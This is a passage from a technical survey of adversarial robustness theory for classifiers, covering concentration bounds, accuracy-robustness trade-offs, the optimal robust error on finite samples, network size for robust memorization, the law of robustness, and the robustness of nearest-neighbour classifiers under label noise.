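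$$1-V\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)r^2/2},$$

where V is the highest density of the class relative to the uniform density. Suppose there are two classes, each uniform over one hemisphere, with n = 1,000 and r = 0.1. Then V = 2 and the probability is at least 99.2%. This holds for the true labelling as well. Only one class need suffer in this way, however, and a constant classifier sacrifices one class completely while protecting the other. With equally frequent classes, the adversarial Bayes risk here is therefore between 0.496 and 0.5.

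**The geometry of the data.** Because of the factor V, the bound is useful only if D does not pack the class into a tiny part of the space. Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which fill a cube. At Euclidean radius 1, this version covers almost all of a class spread evenly over the whole cube, but it is negative, and so useless, for a class that occupies less than about 0.03% of the cube's volume. For pixelwise changes of at most 0.031, the usual radius for CIFAR-10, this form of the bound is negative for every class. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution, more than the dimension, determines how vulnerable a classifier must be.

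*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves a converse: if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its mass in a region of very small volume. (The paper calls such a class "concentrated", which is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure, where large neighbourhoods fill the space.)

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, tested the second premise on images. They searched for half-spaces that contain a set share of the images but have few other images nearby. On simulated Gaussian data, where the correct answer is 84.13%, their method returned 84.18%. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, they found a half-space that contained 5.2% of the held-out images, with only 6.3% in it or within that distance of it. The best result from an earlier method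 was 18.1%.

A single such half-space shows that an error set of this size need not lie near almost every image. The result was measured on held-out images, so the search for the half-space did not inflate it. The corresponding classifier is correct everywhere outside the half-space, and Prescott and colleagues note that it may not be learnable. An actual network's errors may also be scattered so that they lie close to many more images. Concentration can therefore contribute to a particular network's vulnerability even though the distribution does not make that vulnerability inevitable.

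**The size of the error set.** Reducing ordinary error helps little as long as some error remains. In the Gaussian case, cutting α from 1% to one in a million raises the radius the adversary needs to reach 95% of inputs only from about 4.0 to 6.4. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar result for points on a sphere, where the error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error for any model.

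Its data consist of two concentric spheres, one for each label. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives their radii as 1.0 and 1.3. A classifier that compares an input's length with 1.15 makes no errors and withstands every shift of less than 0.15, so the adversarial Bayes risk for such shifts is zero in any dimension. The concentration argument applies to an imperfect classifier on this data, but the transport formula shows that a perfect one exists. Bhagoji and colleagues likewise stress that their bound concerns the best possible classifier, whereas concentration bounds start from a given amount of ordinary error.

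### Accuracy against robustness with unlimited data

The most accurate classifier may not be robust, even when the adversarial Bayes risk is low. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution on which accuracy and robustness conflict however much data the learner has. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of the d remaining features is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, for instance 3/√d.

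Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but the average of the weak features predicts the label with more than 99% accuracy. With d = 10,000, η is 0.03. An adversary who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can give the weak features of one class exactly the distribution they have in the other. The first feature takes only the values +1 and −1, so a change of this size cannot reverse its sign.

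Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. To see why, let a be the classifier's error rate when the first feature agrees with the label and b its error rate when it disagrees. The ordinary error is pa + (1 − p)b, which is at most δ. The attack makes the weak features point to the wrong label, so an input whose first feature agrees with its label now looks like an input from the other class whose first feature disagrees. The classifier labels the attacked input correctly only when it would get such an input wrong, which happens at rate b. By the same reasoning, when the first feature disagrees with the label, the classifier is correct at rate a. The robust accuracy is therefore at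 most pb + (1 − p)a. Since p is at least one half, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the ordinary error.

A 99% accurate classifier must correctly classify most of the 5% of inputs whose first feature is misleading. It can do this only if the weak features, which the adversary controls, override the first one.

A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. This is the best possible robust accuracy. For any radius from η up to, but not including, 1, the adversary can shift the weak features of both classes to mean zero, which leaves the first feature as the only information. The adversarial Bayes risk is then exactly 5%. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that the choice of objective determines which classifier a learner with unlimited data gets. A standard linear method that minimizes the ordinary loss over D reaches more than 99% ordinary accuracy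 and less than 1% robust accuracy, while minimizing the adversarial loss gives 95% for both. (This result uses a slightly larger η, of at least 4/√d.)

Yang and colleagues reply that the conflict comes from overlapping classes. The Gaussian features have unlimited range, so inputs with opposite labels can lie arbitrarily close together. The theorem also needs a radius of at least 2η, the full distance between the two means of a weak feature. Data that is r-separated, with differently labelled inputs at least 2r apart, has no such overlap. The robust and accurate classifier they proved to exist for such data assigns each input to the class whose support is nearest. An adversary can move an input at most r from its own class, which leaves it at least r from every other class. The transport formula gives the same result, since classes more than 2r apart contain no pairs to match.

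A conflict requires overlap, because without overlap some classifier has zero robust risk and therefore zero ordinary error. Overlap is not sufficient, though, since the two Gaussian classes above overlap and the same classifier is optimal with and without the adversary. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the conflict to a mismatch between the adversary's distance measure and the shape of the data. For example, suppose ‖μ‖ is still 2, but μ has one coordinate of about 1.73 and 100 coordinates of 0.1. An adversary that can change every coordinate by up to 0.1 can erase the difference between the classes in the 100 weak coordinates, so the best robust classifier ignores them.

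Accuracy and robustness can also conflict when the classes differ in spread. Pydi and Jog worked out the case of two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean and different variances. With standard deviations of 2 and 1, the most accurate classifier assigns inputs within 1.36 of the centre to the narrow class. Against an adversary of radius r = 0.5, the best robust classifier extends that region to 2.35. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves that for sufficiently regular distributions, the boundary moves by an amount at most proportional to r.

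The formulas give these values for the five distributions:

| Distribution and adversary | Lowest ordinary error | Robust risk of the most accurate classifier | Adversarial Bayes risk | Ordinary error of the best robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, threshold at 0.5, r = 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Two Gaussians, l2 radius 0.5 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| One strong and 100 weak coordinates, change of 0.1 in each | 2.3% | 7.9% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
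| Wide and narrow Gaussians, r = 0.5 | 33.9% | 51.9% | 45.5% | 38.9% |
| Tsipras and colleagues, p = 0.95, η = 3/√d, change of 2η in each | under 0.2% | over 97% | 5% | 5% |

In the first two rows, an adversary raises the error, but a single classifier can be both the most accurate and the most robust. In the last three rows, maximizing either accuracy or robustness means giving up some of the other. For the wide and narrow Gaussians, the most accurate classifier has a higher error under attack than a constant classifier.

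*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing a classifier's robust risk with the ordinary Bayes risk. Up to constant factors, the difference is the sum of the classifier's ordinary excess error and the probability that an input lies within r of a change in its output. Moving the classifier's boundary to where inputs are rarer can lower the robust risk by reducing this probability, even if it increases the ordinary error. Part of the difference can remain even when the distribution is known, like the 20% in the running example.

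It is harder to tell whether images belong with the first rows or the last. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 lowered ordinary test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 79.6%. A conflict in the distribution could cause this drop, but so could a poor training method. Yang and colleagues favour the second explanation because they measured a wide separation between classes. They also found that adding dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, to one robust training method raised both ordinary and robust test accuracy on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. This result shows that training can be improved, but not that the distribution of images has no conflict, because even under an unavoidable trade-off, a classifier that is not yet on the frontier can gain in both.

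## Robustness on a fixed finite sample

The adversarial Bayes risk depends on the data distribution, which is unknown. Its counterpart for a sample S of n labelled points is the lowest empirical robust risk that any classifier can have on S. This sample optimum depends only on known points, and for two classes it can be computed exactly.

### Samples that allow zero robust error

Suppose the adversary can move a point by up to r, and any two sample points with different labels lie more than 2r apart. Then the classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest sample point has zero empirical robust risk, because a sample point moved by at most r is still closer to where it started than to any sample point with another label. The nearest-support classifier works on r-separated distributions for the same reason. The argument holds for any number of classes and any labels, even labels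 assigned at random.

In the five-point example, the closest points with different labels are 0.38 and 0.67. They are 0.29 apart, so a classifier with zero empirical robust risk exists for every r below 0.145.

A conflict is a pair of differently labelled points that are at most 2r apart. As in the transport argument, no classifier can be robustly correct on both points.

### Counting the unavoidable errors

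With two classes, the conflicts form a graph in which every edge joins a label-0 point to a label-1 point. No classifier is robustly correct on both points of a conflicting pair. If a set of points has no conflicts, the nearest-point rule using only that set is robustly correct on every point in it. The sample optimum is therefore the smallest number of points whose removal leaves no conflicts, divided by n.

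A matching is a collection of conflicts in which no point appears twice. Each conflict in a matching costs at least one error, and these errors fall on different points, so every classifier makes at least as many errors as the largest matching has conflicts. The König-Egerváry theorem, to which Bhagoji and colleagues trace the finite case of their transport formula, states that this number is also enough. If the largest matching has M conflicts,

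$$\min_f R_U(f;S)=\frac{M}{n}.$$

A marking procedure finds the M points to give up. Start from a largest matching, then:

1. Mark every label-0 point outside the matching.
2. Mark every label-1 point that conflicts with a marked label-0 point.
3. Mark the matching partners of those label-1 points, and go back to step 2 until nothing changes.

The procedure then gives up the marked label-1 points and the unmarked label-0 points. This includes at least one point from every conflict, because a marked label-0 point conflicts only with marked label-1 points. It never includes both points of a matched pair, because marking a label-1 point also marks its partner. Every point given up belongs to the matching. Step 1 ensures this for the label-0 points, and a marked label-1 point outside the matching would make a larger matching possible. The procedure therefore gives up at most one point from each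 matched pair, which is at most M points in total.

Suppose we add two points to the running example, 0.44 with label 0 and 0.55 with label 1, and keep r = 0.1. The sample then has two conflicts, 0.38 with 0.55 and 0.44 with 0.55. Both involve 0.55, so the largest matching has one conflict and the sample optimum is 1/7, or about 0.14. If the matching pairs 0.44 with 0.55, the procedure marks 0.05, 0.21 and 0.38, then 0.55, then 0.44, and gives up only 0.55.

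Any threshold above 0.54 and up to 0.57 achieves this optimum. The true labelling, with its threshold at 0.50, has an empirical robust risk of 2/7 because the adversary can push both new points across that threshold. On this sample, RERM over thresholds would therefore choose a threshold in the optimal range over the true labelling, although either choice has a population robust risk of 0.20.

### Why the sample optimum is optimistic

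The sample optimum of 1/7 is below the population optimum of 0.20. The optimum on a single sample can also be above the population optimum. For example, the points 0.45 and 0.55 conflict, so the optimum on a sample of just these two is 1/2. Averaged over samples, however, the sample optimum is at most the population optimum.

For any classifier f chosen before the data, the empirical robust risk averages to the population robust risk. On each sample, the minimum over all classifiers is at most the risk of f. Averaging over samples and then choosing the best f gives

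$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\min_f R_U(f;S)\Big]\ \le\ \inf_f\ \mathbb{E}_S\big[R_U(f;S)\big]=R^*_U(D).$$

The left side allows a different classifier for every sample, while the right side requires one classifier for all of them.

The difference can be large. In the running example, two random inputs conflict with probability 0.04. The sample optimum is 1/2 when they conflict and 0 otherwise, so it averages only 0.02 over samples of size two. This average cannot fall as the sample grows, because a classifier's risk on n + 1 points is the average of its risks on the n + 1 smaller samples that each leave out one point. The optimum on the larger sample is therefore at least the average of the optima on the smaller ones.

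In high dimensions, the sample optimum can be far too optimistic. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, note that points drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions are almost certainly all at least 1 apart if their number grows only polynomially with d. Suppose a coin toss decides each label, so the labels follow no pattern. Every classifier then has a population robust risk of at least 1/2, but the sample is still well separated, so the sample optimum is almost certainly 0 for any r below 1/2.

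### Separation and optimum error on image datasets

Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between differently labelled images in four datasets. Distance is the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The last column gives the usual attack radius divided by half the smallest training distance. A value below 1 means no training images conflict.

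| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training image | Radius divided by half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.29 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with more than one label. Restricted ImageNet has three such pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. No classifier can be correct on two identical images with different labels, even at radius zero. Apart from these exceptions, the sample optimum at the usual radii is zero on every training set.

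Yang and colleagues warn that the whole distribution may contain close pairs with different labels that are too rare to appear in these images. The minimum distance can only fall as a dataset grows, so the value measured on these images is an optimistic estimate for the distribution. The test images provide some reassurance, because each also lies far from every training image of another class.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the optimum itself for pairs of classes. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, listed the pairs of images at most 2r apart and ran a standard matching algorithm. For pixelwise changes, the optimum was almost always zero until the radius reached 0.5, where an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

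For Euclidean distance, adversarially trained networks had a higher error under attack than the optimum. Training stopped converging beyond a radius of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST (a collection of clothing images) and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Yet the CIFAR-10 classes were the best separated of the three, since an adversary needed a much larger radius to force every classifier down to chance. Rare conflicts missing from the sample cannot explain the gap between the networks and the optimum, because both were evaluated on the same images.

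### More than two classes

With three or more classes, pairwise conflicts no longer fully determine the optimal 0-1 loss. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, also record larger groups of differently labelled points that the adversary can perturb into the same input.

Suppose three points from three classes form an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.8, and the adversary can move each point by up to r = 1. The balls of radius 1 around any two points overlap, but no input lies in all three balls, because the centre is 1.04 from each point. A deterministic classifier can be robustly correct on only one point, so its error is at least 2/3. A randomized classifier can reduce the error to 1/2 by giving each of the two labels probability 1/2 wherever two balls overlap. If the sides shrink to 1.7, the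 adversary can move all three points to the centre, and randomizing no longer helps.

For randomized classifiers, the optimum is the solution of a linear program. Its variables are the probabilities of being robustly correct at each sample point, and they must sum to at most 1 over any group of conflicting points that can all be perturbed to the same input. For ordinary classifiers, the problem is to find the largest set of points without conflicts, which is NP-hard in general. With two classes, the conflict graph has no odd cycles, so randomizing does not help and matching solves the problem efficiently. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* extends this kind of bound to other losses, such as the cross-entropy used in training.

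On real images, the larger groups mattered little at moderate radii. At Euclidean radius 3, the CIFAR-10 training set contains about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the computed lower bound on the optimum.

Dai and colleagues compared the optimum on the full training sets with the best certified models on a public leaderboard:

| Dataset | Euclidean radius | Optimum on the training set | Error of the best certified model |
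|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

The last column may overstate the true gap, because a certificate gives only a lower bound on robust accuracy. Attacks, which give an upper bound, also found a large gap. On planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images of each, an adversarially trained network could not reduce its error much below 60% at a radius where the optimal error was close to zero. Larger architectures helped a little at small radii but not at larger ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that either the training procedure or the set of functions the network can represent may be responsible.

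### The network size that robust memorization requires

A nearest-point classifier must store the whole sample. How large must a neural network be to do as well on the training points? Research on robust memorization usually asks for a size that works for every dataset of N points in d dimensions. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, express the answer through the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\text{robustness radius}}{\text{half the smallest distance between differently labelled points}}.$$

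A ratio above 1 would make some balls with different labels overlap. In the five-point example, ρ is 0.1/0.145, or 0.69.

A ReLU network needs about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, to memorize the labels without robustness. Kim and colleagues proved that the parameter counts in the table below are enough to memorize them robustly on Euclidean balls. The table leaves out logarithmic and constant factors and the d parameters that connect the network to its input.

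| Ratio ρ | Sufficient number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | N d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2), with a small error |
| From there up to 1 | N d² ρ⁴ |

At tiny ratios, robustness therefore adds almost nothing to the sufficient number of parameters. In the third range, doubling the ratio multiplies that number by 16, and it reaches the order of N d² as ρ approaches 1.

The small error in the second row matters for worst-case robustness because the network may mislabel an arbitrarily small fraction of each ball, and an adversary needs only one mislabeled point. For ratios up to 1/√d, about N parameters are enough to remove the error completely. Kim and colleagues derive this from a construction in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025).

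These constructions first project the data onto m dimensions, where m is much smaller than d. The projection shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(m/d) but leaves the radius of each ball unchanged. The balls stay apart only if the ratio ρ is at most of the order of √(m/d), so a larger ratio requires a wider network, with m of the order of ρ²d.

Some datasets require this width. In one example, the origin has label 2 and the d standard basis vectors have label 1. Half the distance between the classes is 1/2, so each ball has radius ρ/2. If the first layer has m units, there is a subspace of dimension at least d − m along which moving an input never changes the network's output. The squared distance from the basis vectors to this subspace averages at most m/d, so at least one of them lies within √(m/d) of it. If ρ exceeds √(m/d), the adversary can move that vector and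 the origin to two inputs with the same output. The first layer therefore needs at least ρ²d units.

This argument and a second one based on VC dimension give lower bounds on the number of parameters, but these bounds do not match the table outside its first row. For example, when d = √N and the ratio is fixed at a value such as 1/2, the lower bound is of order N, while the sufficient number is of order N².

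For pixelwise perturbations with a ratio above 1/2, Kim and colleagues showed that some datasets need a first layer whose width is at least the smaller of d and N − 1. SVHN's ratio of 0.66 is in this range, and its images have 3,072 dimensions. The bound comes from a dataset chosen to be difficult, so SVHN itself may not need such a width. The five-point example needs only a single threshold.

**Width and the number of points.** Egosi and colleagues studied networks narrower than the input dimension. They proved that a width proportional to log N is both necessary and sufficient for a robustness radius that does not shrink as N grows. In terms of ρ, some dataset defeats every network of width k, however deep, once

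$$\rho>4832\,N^{-2/k}.$$

Ordinary memorization can use a constant width of 12, so this result implies that such networks must eventually lose robustness as N grows. But the constant in the bound is so large that, for width 12, the bound has no effect until N exceeds 10²². Given enough depth, a width of d + 6 is sufficient for every ratio below 1.

All these counts concern the training points alone, and a low population robust risk can require far larger networks.

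### The law of robustness

Another way to measure robustness is by how steep the function behind a classifier is. A real-valued function is L-Lipschitz if its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them, and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest such L. If a classifier outputs the sign of an L-Lipschitz function, and the function equals 1 or −1 at a training point, then moving the input less than 1/L from that point cannot change the classifier's output.

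Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound on L for functions that fit noisy data. If a function from a class with p parameters fits n points in d dimensions closely enough, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how closely it fits. About n parameters are normally enough to fit n points, but keeping L constant takes about nd. Bubeck and Sellke call this the law of robustness. It has four premises:

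- **Isoperimetry.** Every L-Lipschitz function of a random input stays close to its mean, and the probability of a deviation of t or more is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. Suitably scaled Gaussian distributions and the uniform distribution on a sphere satisfy this, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- **Noisy labels.** The input does not determine the label completely. The variance that remains, averaged over inputs, is σ² > 0.
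- **A fit below the noise level.** The mean squared error on the sample is at most σ² − ε for some positive ε.
- **Bounded parameters.** The p parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and the function depends smoothly on them.

The proof begins with one fixed L-Lipschitz function and random labels of 1 and −1. The function's mean is far from at least one of the labels, so by isoperimetry its value comes near that label with probability only about exp(−d/L²). Many of the n points have that label, so the function fits the whole sample with probability about exp(−nd/L²). A class of K functions contains one that fits with probability at most K exp(−nd/L²), which is negligible unless log K is at least nd/L². A smooth class with p parameters behaves like a finite class with log K of about p, so p must be at least of order nd/L².

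The bound is nearly the best possible. If the inputs are well separated, one can put a smooth bump around each training point x, with height equal to its label y, and add the bumps. The sum fits every label and has a bounded Lipschitz constant. Storing the points and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

Without label noise, a small class might contain a smooth function that is correct. With noise, a learner can avoid the bound by stopping before the training error falls below σ². Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one does not avoid the bound, because almost the same law applies to the small network.

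**Estimates for real data.** For the MNIST training set, nd is about 47 million if every pixel counts as a dimension. Bubeck and Sellke argue that the images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they estimate that a robust model needs 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robust models of 2021 had.

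Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative. The experiments measured robust accuracy on test images under pixelwise changes, whereas the theorem concerns training error and Euclidean distance. The proven constants are also too small for predictions on this scale. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, states the bound with explicit constants as

$$L\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{cQ}},$$

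where Q is roughly p times a logarithmic factor. Even with ε = c = 1, the bound for MNIST exceeds 1 only if Q is below about 180. Peter did not try to optimize the constants, so the theorem establishes how L scales with n, d and p but does not provide a parameter count for a particular dataset.

Networks that robustly memorize N points with only √N parameters are consistent with the law because Q depends on more than the parameter count p. It also includes the logarithm of how strongly a small change in the parameters can affect the function. This effect can grow exponentially with depth, and a network with constant width and √N parameters has about √N layers. Q can then be of order N even though p is only √N.

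Requiring a small Lipschitz constant L is also stricter than requiring robust memorization. A function can be flat around every training point and very steep in between, which gives it a large L but also a large robustness radius at those points. The law therefore does not set a minimum size for robust memorization.

The law of robustness began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj about networks with one hidden layer and weights of any size. Bubeck and Sellke proved the law for networks with bounded weights and showed that three-layer networks with unbounded weights can violate it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear unit. A network with m hidden units that fits n noisy points must have a Lipschitz constant of at least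 about √(n/m). Each unit bends the function along a hyperplane, and bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel, so a small Lipschitz constant limits every bend, however large the original weights are. For other types of unit, the paper settles only some cases.

Whether the bound includes the factor d depends on the input distribution. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) replaces isoperimetry with the much weaker condition that the inputs are bounded. Its lower bound for polynomially bounded weights is of order √(n/p), without the d. A second bound, of order n^(1/d), holds for any number of parameters but is almost vacuous in high dimensions. For MNIST, n^(1/d) is about 1.01. Peter obtained the original rate under a weaker concentration condition than isoperimetry, and also for inputs that form a Markov chain, where each input may depend on the previous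 one.

The law concerns real-valued functions, but *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg et al., 2026) proves a counterpart for classifiers. It replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average robustness radius, the expected distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a classifier that fits n points and is from a finite class of size e^p, with p at least n, this radius is at most of order p/(n√d). When p = n, the bound is of order 1/√d, which matches the radius the original law suggests. A constant average radius requires p at least of order n√d, compared with nd for a constant Lipschitz constant.

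Meeting the law's parameter requirement does not ensure a low robust risk on new data. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the two a "fantastic open problem", and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, establish part of it for squared error. No function can have a population error below σ², with or without an adversary. If the training error is T, an adversary with radius r can raise it to at most (√T + Lr)². The robust generalization gap is therefore at least

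$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{T}+Lr\big)^2.$$

With σ² = 0.25, T = 0.09 and Lr = 0.1, the robust training error is at most 0.16 and the gap is at least 0.09. If a larger network fits the same data equally well with a smaller L, this lower bound on the gap rises, because the smoother fit lowers the robust error on the sample while the noise keeps the population error at 0.25 or above.

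## The limit of unlimited data and the nearest-neighbour classifier

The nearest-point rule, which has zero empirical robust risk on a well-separated sample, is the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier (1-NN). More generally, the k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) gives an input the majority label among the k closest training points. Their robustness on new inputs depends on k and on label noise, and for small k more data can make them less robust.

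### Three sources of robustness

Wang and colleagues used k-NN to test their framework, which distinguishes distributional robustness (the limit of unlimited training data), finite-sample robustness (the behaviour with n training points) and algorithmic robustness (the difference made by the choice of procedure). They compare the three to bias, variance and algorithmic effects. All three concern new inputs drawn from D, not the training points.

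The analogy with bias and variance is loose. Expected squared error at sample size n is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance, but no such sum holds for the three kinds of robustness. Distributional robustness is already the limit of one particular algorithm, so the algorithmic part is not separate from it. A finite sample can also make a classifier more robust, whereas variance can only add to the error. For example, 1-NN trained on a single point is perfectly robust because it gives every input the same label.

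The framework's main result on k-NN also fits the bias-variance analogy badly. For small k, robustness fails because of random fluctuations in the training labels, which a statistician would normally call variance. But these fluctuations do not average out as n grows, so the framework classifies the failure as one of distributional robustness, its counterpart of bias. The framework still provides a clear question to ask about any fragile classifier: whether more data would fix it.

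### Why 1-NN fails when labels are noisy

Suppose every example, in training and in testing, has a 10% chance of carrying the wrong label. In a large sample, the nearest training point is so close to the test input that both nearly always have the same correct label. 1-NN then agrees with the test label if both labels are right or both are wrong, so its accuracy tends to

$$0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82.$$

The Bayes classifier, which always gives the more likely label, has an accuracy of 90%.

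Robustness is much worse. Each training point is its own nearest neighbour, so the output can be constant within r of an input only if all the training points in that range share a label. Take the running example with r = 0.1 and an input between 0.1 and 0.4. Each training point has a 20% chance of landing within reach of the adversary and a 10% chance of being mislabelled, so it has a 2% chance of being both. The probability that the input is robust is therefore at most

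$$0.98^n+0.82^n,$$

where the second term allows for the case in which every training point within reach is mislabelled.

| Training points | Highest possible chance that the input is robust |
|---|---|
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 200 | 1.8% |
| 500 | under 0.01% |

More data leaves the accuracy near 82% and drives the robustness to zero. A test of ordinary accuracy would not reveal this.

Wang and colleagues proved that the same happens for every fixed k. If the inputs have a density, and both labels are possible at x with probabilities that vary continuously nearby, then the robustness radius at x tends to zero. The proof places many small, disjoint balls within a tiny distance of x. Once n is large, each ball contains at least k training points, so the k nearest neighbours of its centre all lie inside it, and the labels in different balls are independent. Each group of neighbours has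 some fixed chance of all being labelled 1 and some fixed chance of all being labelled 0. With enough balls, both happen, and the adversary can change the output by moving x to one of the centres.

A larger fixed k only delays the collapse in robustness. With 10% noise, a group of 11 neighbours has a wrong majority about 0.03% of the time. But with a million training points in the running example, about 200,000 lie within the adversary's reach, enough for about 18,000 separate groups of 11. An input far from the class boundary then has less than a 1% chance of being robust, even though 11-NN is within a tenth of a percentage point of the Bayes classifier's accuracy.

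**Other classifiers that fit noisy labels.** Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, extended the argument to any classifier that fits every noisy training label. Let N be the number of balls of radius r/2 needed to cover the possible inputs, and let ν be the noise rate. If the sample size is at least

$$\frac{8N}{\nu}\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ the adversary can force an error, judged by the noiseless labels, on at least a quarter of inputs. The running example needs N = 10 balls, so for δ = 0.01 the theorem asks for about 6,100 points. The direct calculation for 1-NN shows robustness nearly gone at 200.

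In high dimensions the theorem requires an enormous amount of data. For all possible 28-by-28-pixel images and a pixelwise radius of 0.2, it would take more than 10^500 examples. No general theorem can reduce this requirement much. Paleka and Sanyal describe a distribution on a d-dimensional sphere for which some classifier fits 1.01^d noisy labels and is still robust almost everywhere. Such a classifier can confine each wrong label to a tiny neighbourhood of its training point, and in high dimensions few inputs lie that close to a training point. 1-NN instead spreads each wrong label over every input closest to that point. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) found that fitting noise exactly can also harm robustness when the task is to predict a number, even under small attacks.

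### Averaging over more neighbours

If k grows with the sample size n, k-NN can average out the noise. For ordinary accuracy, it is enough that k tends to infinity while k/n tends to zero. Robustness requires a stronger condition, because the adversary searches the whole neighbourhood of x for a point where the average is wrong.

Wang and colleagues therefore required the average label to be close to its expected value in every ball containing k training points at once. They showed that k of order

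$$\sqrt{dn\log n}$$

is large enough, where d is the dimension of the inputs. As n grows, k-NN then becomes robust wherever the Bayes classifier is. In the running example with 10% noise and r = 0.1, its robustness tends to 0.80. Its astuteness tends to 0.72, because a tenth of the labels on the robust inputs are wrong.

This k is too large to use in practice. For the MNIST training set, the formula gives about 22,700 neighbours even with a constant of 1, but each digit has only about 6,000 images.

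Whether k must be so large was left open. In the noisy running example with a million training points, the formula gives a k of about 3,700, but with k = 31 the chance that any run of 31 neighbouring points away from the class boundary has a wrong majority is already below 1%. This is an easy case, since the noise is 10% everywhere. More neighbours are needed near a boundary where the two labels become almost equally likely.

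### The modified 1-NN algorithm

Wang and colleagues also looked for a way to keep k = 1. 1-NN is robust when differently labelled training points are far apart and test inputs lie close to training points, so they remove training points until the differently labelled ones are separated. Their algorithm takes a separation r, a confidence margin Δ and a failure probability δ:

1. For each training point, average the labels of its 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ² nearest training points. If the average is within Δ of one half, the point gets no confident label. Otherwise its confident label is the majority label.
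2. Mark a point as reliable if its own label matches its confident label and every training point within r has that same confident label.
3. Find the largest subset of the training data that includes all the reliable points and has no differently labelled points within r of each other.
4. Run 1-NN on that subset.

Many neighbours are used to decide which points to keep, but only one is used to classify an input.

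The guarantee covers inputs in dense regions where one label has a probability above 1/2 + Δ throughout a sufficiently large neighbourhood. With 10% noise, Δ must be below 0.4, because no label is more than 90% likely. Ordinary 1-NN needs noise-free labels in these regions.

The paper states a robustness radius of nearly r for these inputs, but the separation step of its proof supports only about r/2. If kept points with different labels lie just over r apart, 1-NN switches labels halfway between them, so an input at one of those points can have a robustness radius of about r/2. To guarantee radius r, this argument would need a separation of 2r.

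**Experiments.** The tests used three datasets:

- Halfmoon, two interleaved crescents of points in the plane, with 2,000 training and 1,000 test points.
- MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, with 1,000 training and 500 test images of each.
- Abalone, where the task is to tell from seven measurements whether a shellfish is older than 10.5 years, with 500 training and 100 test examples.

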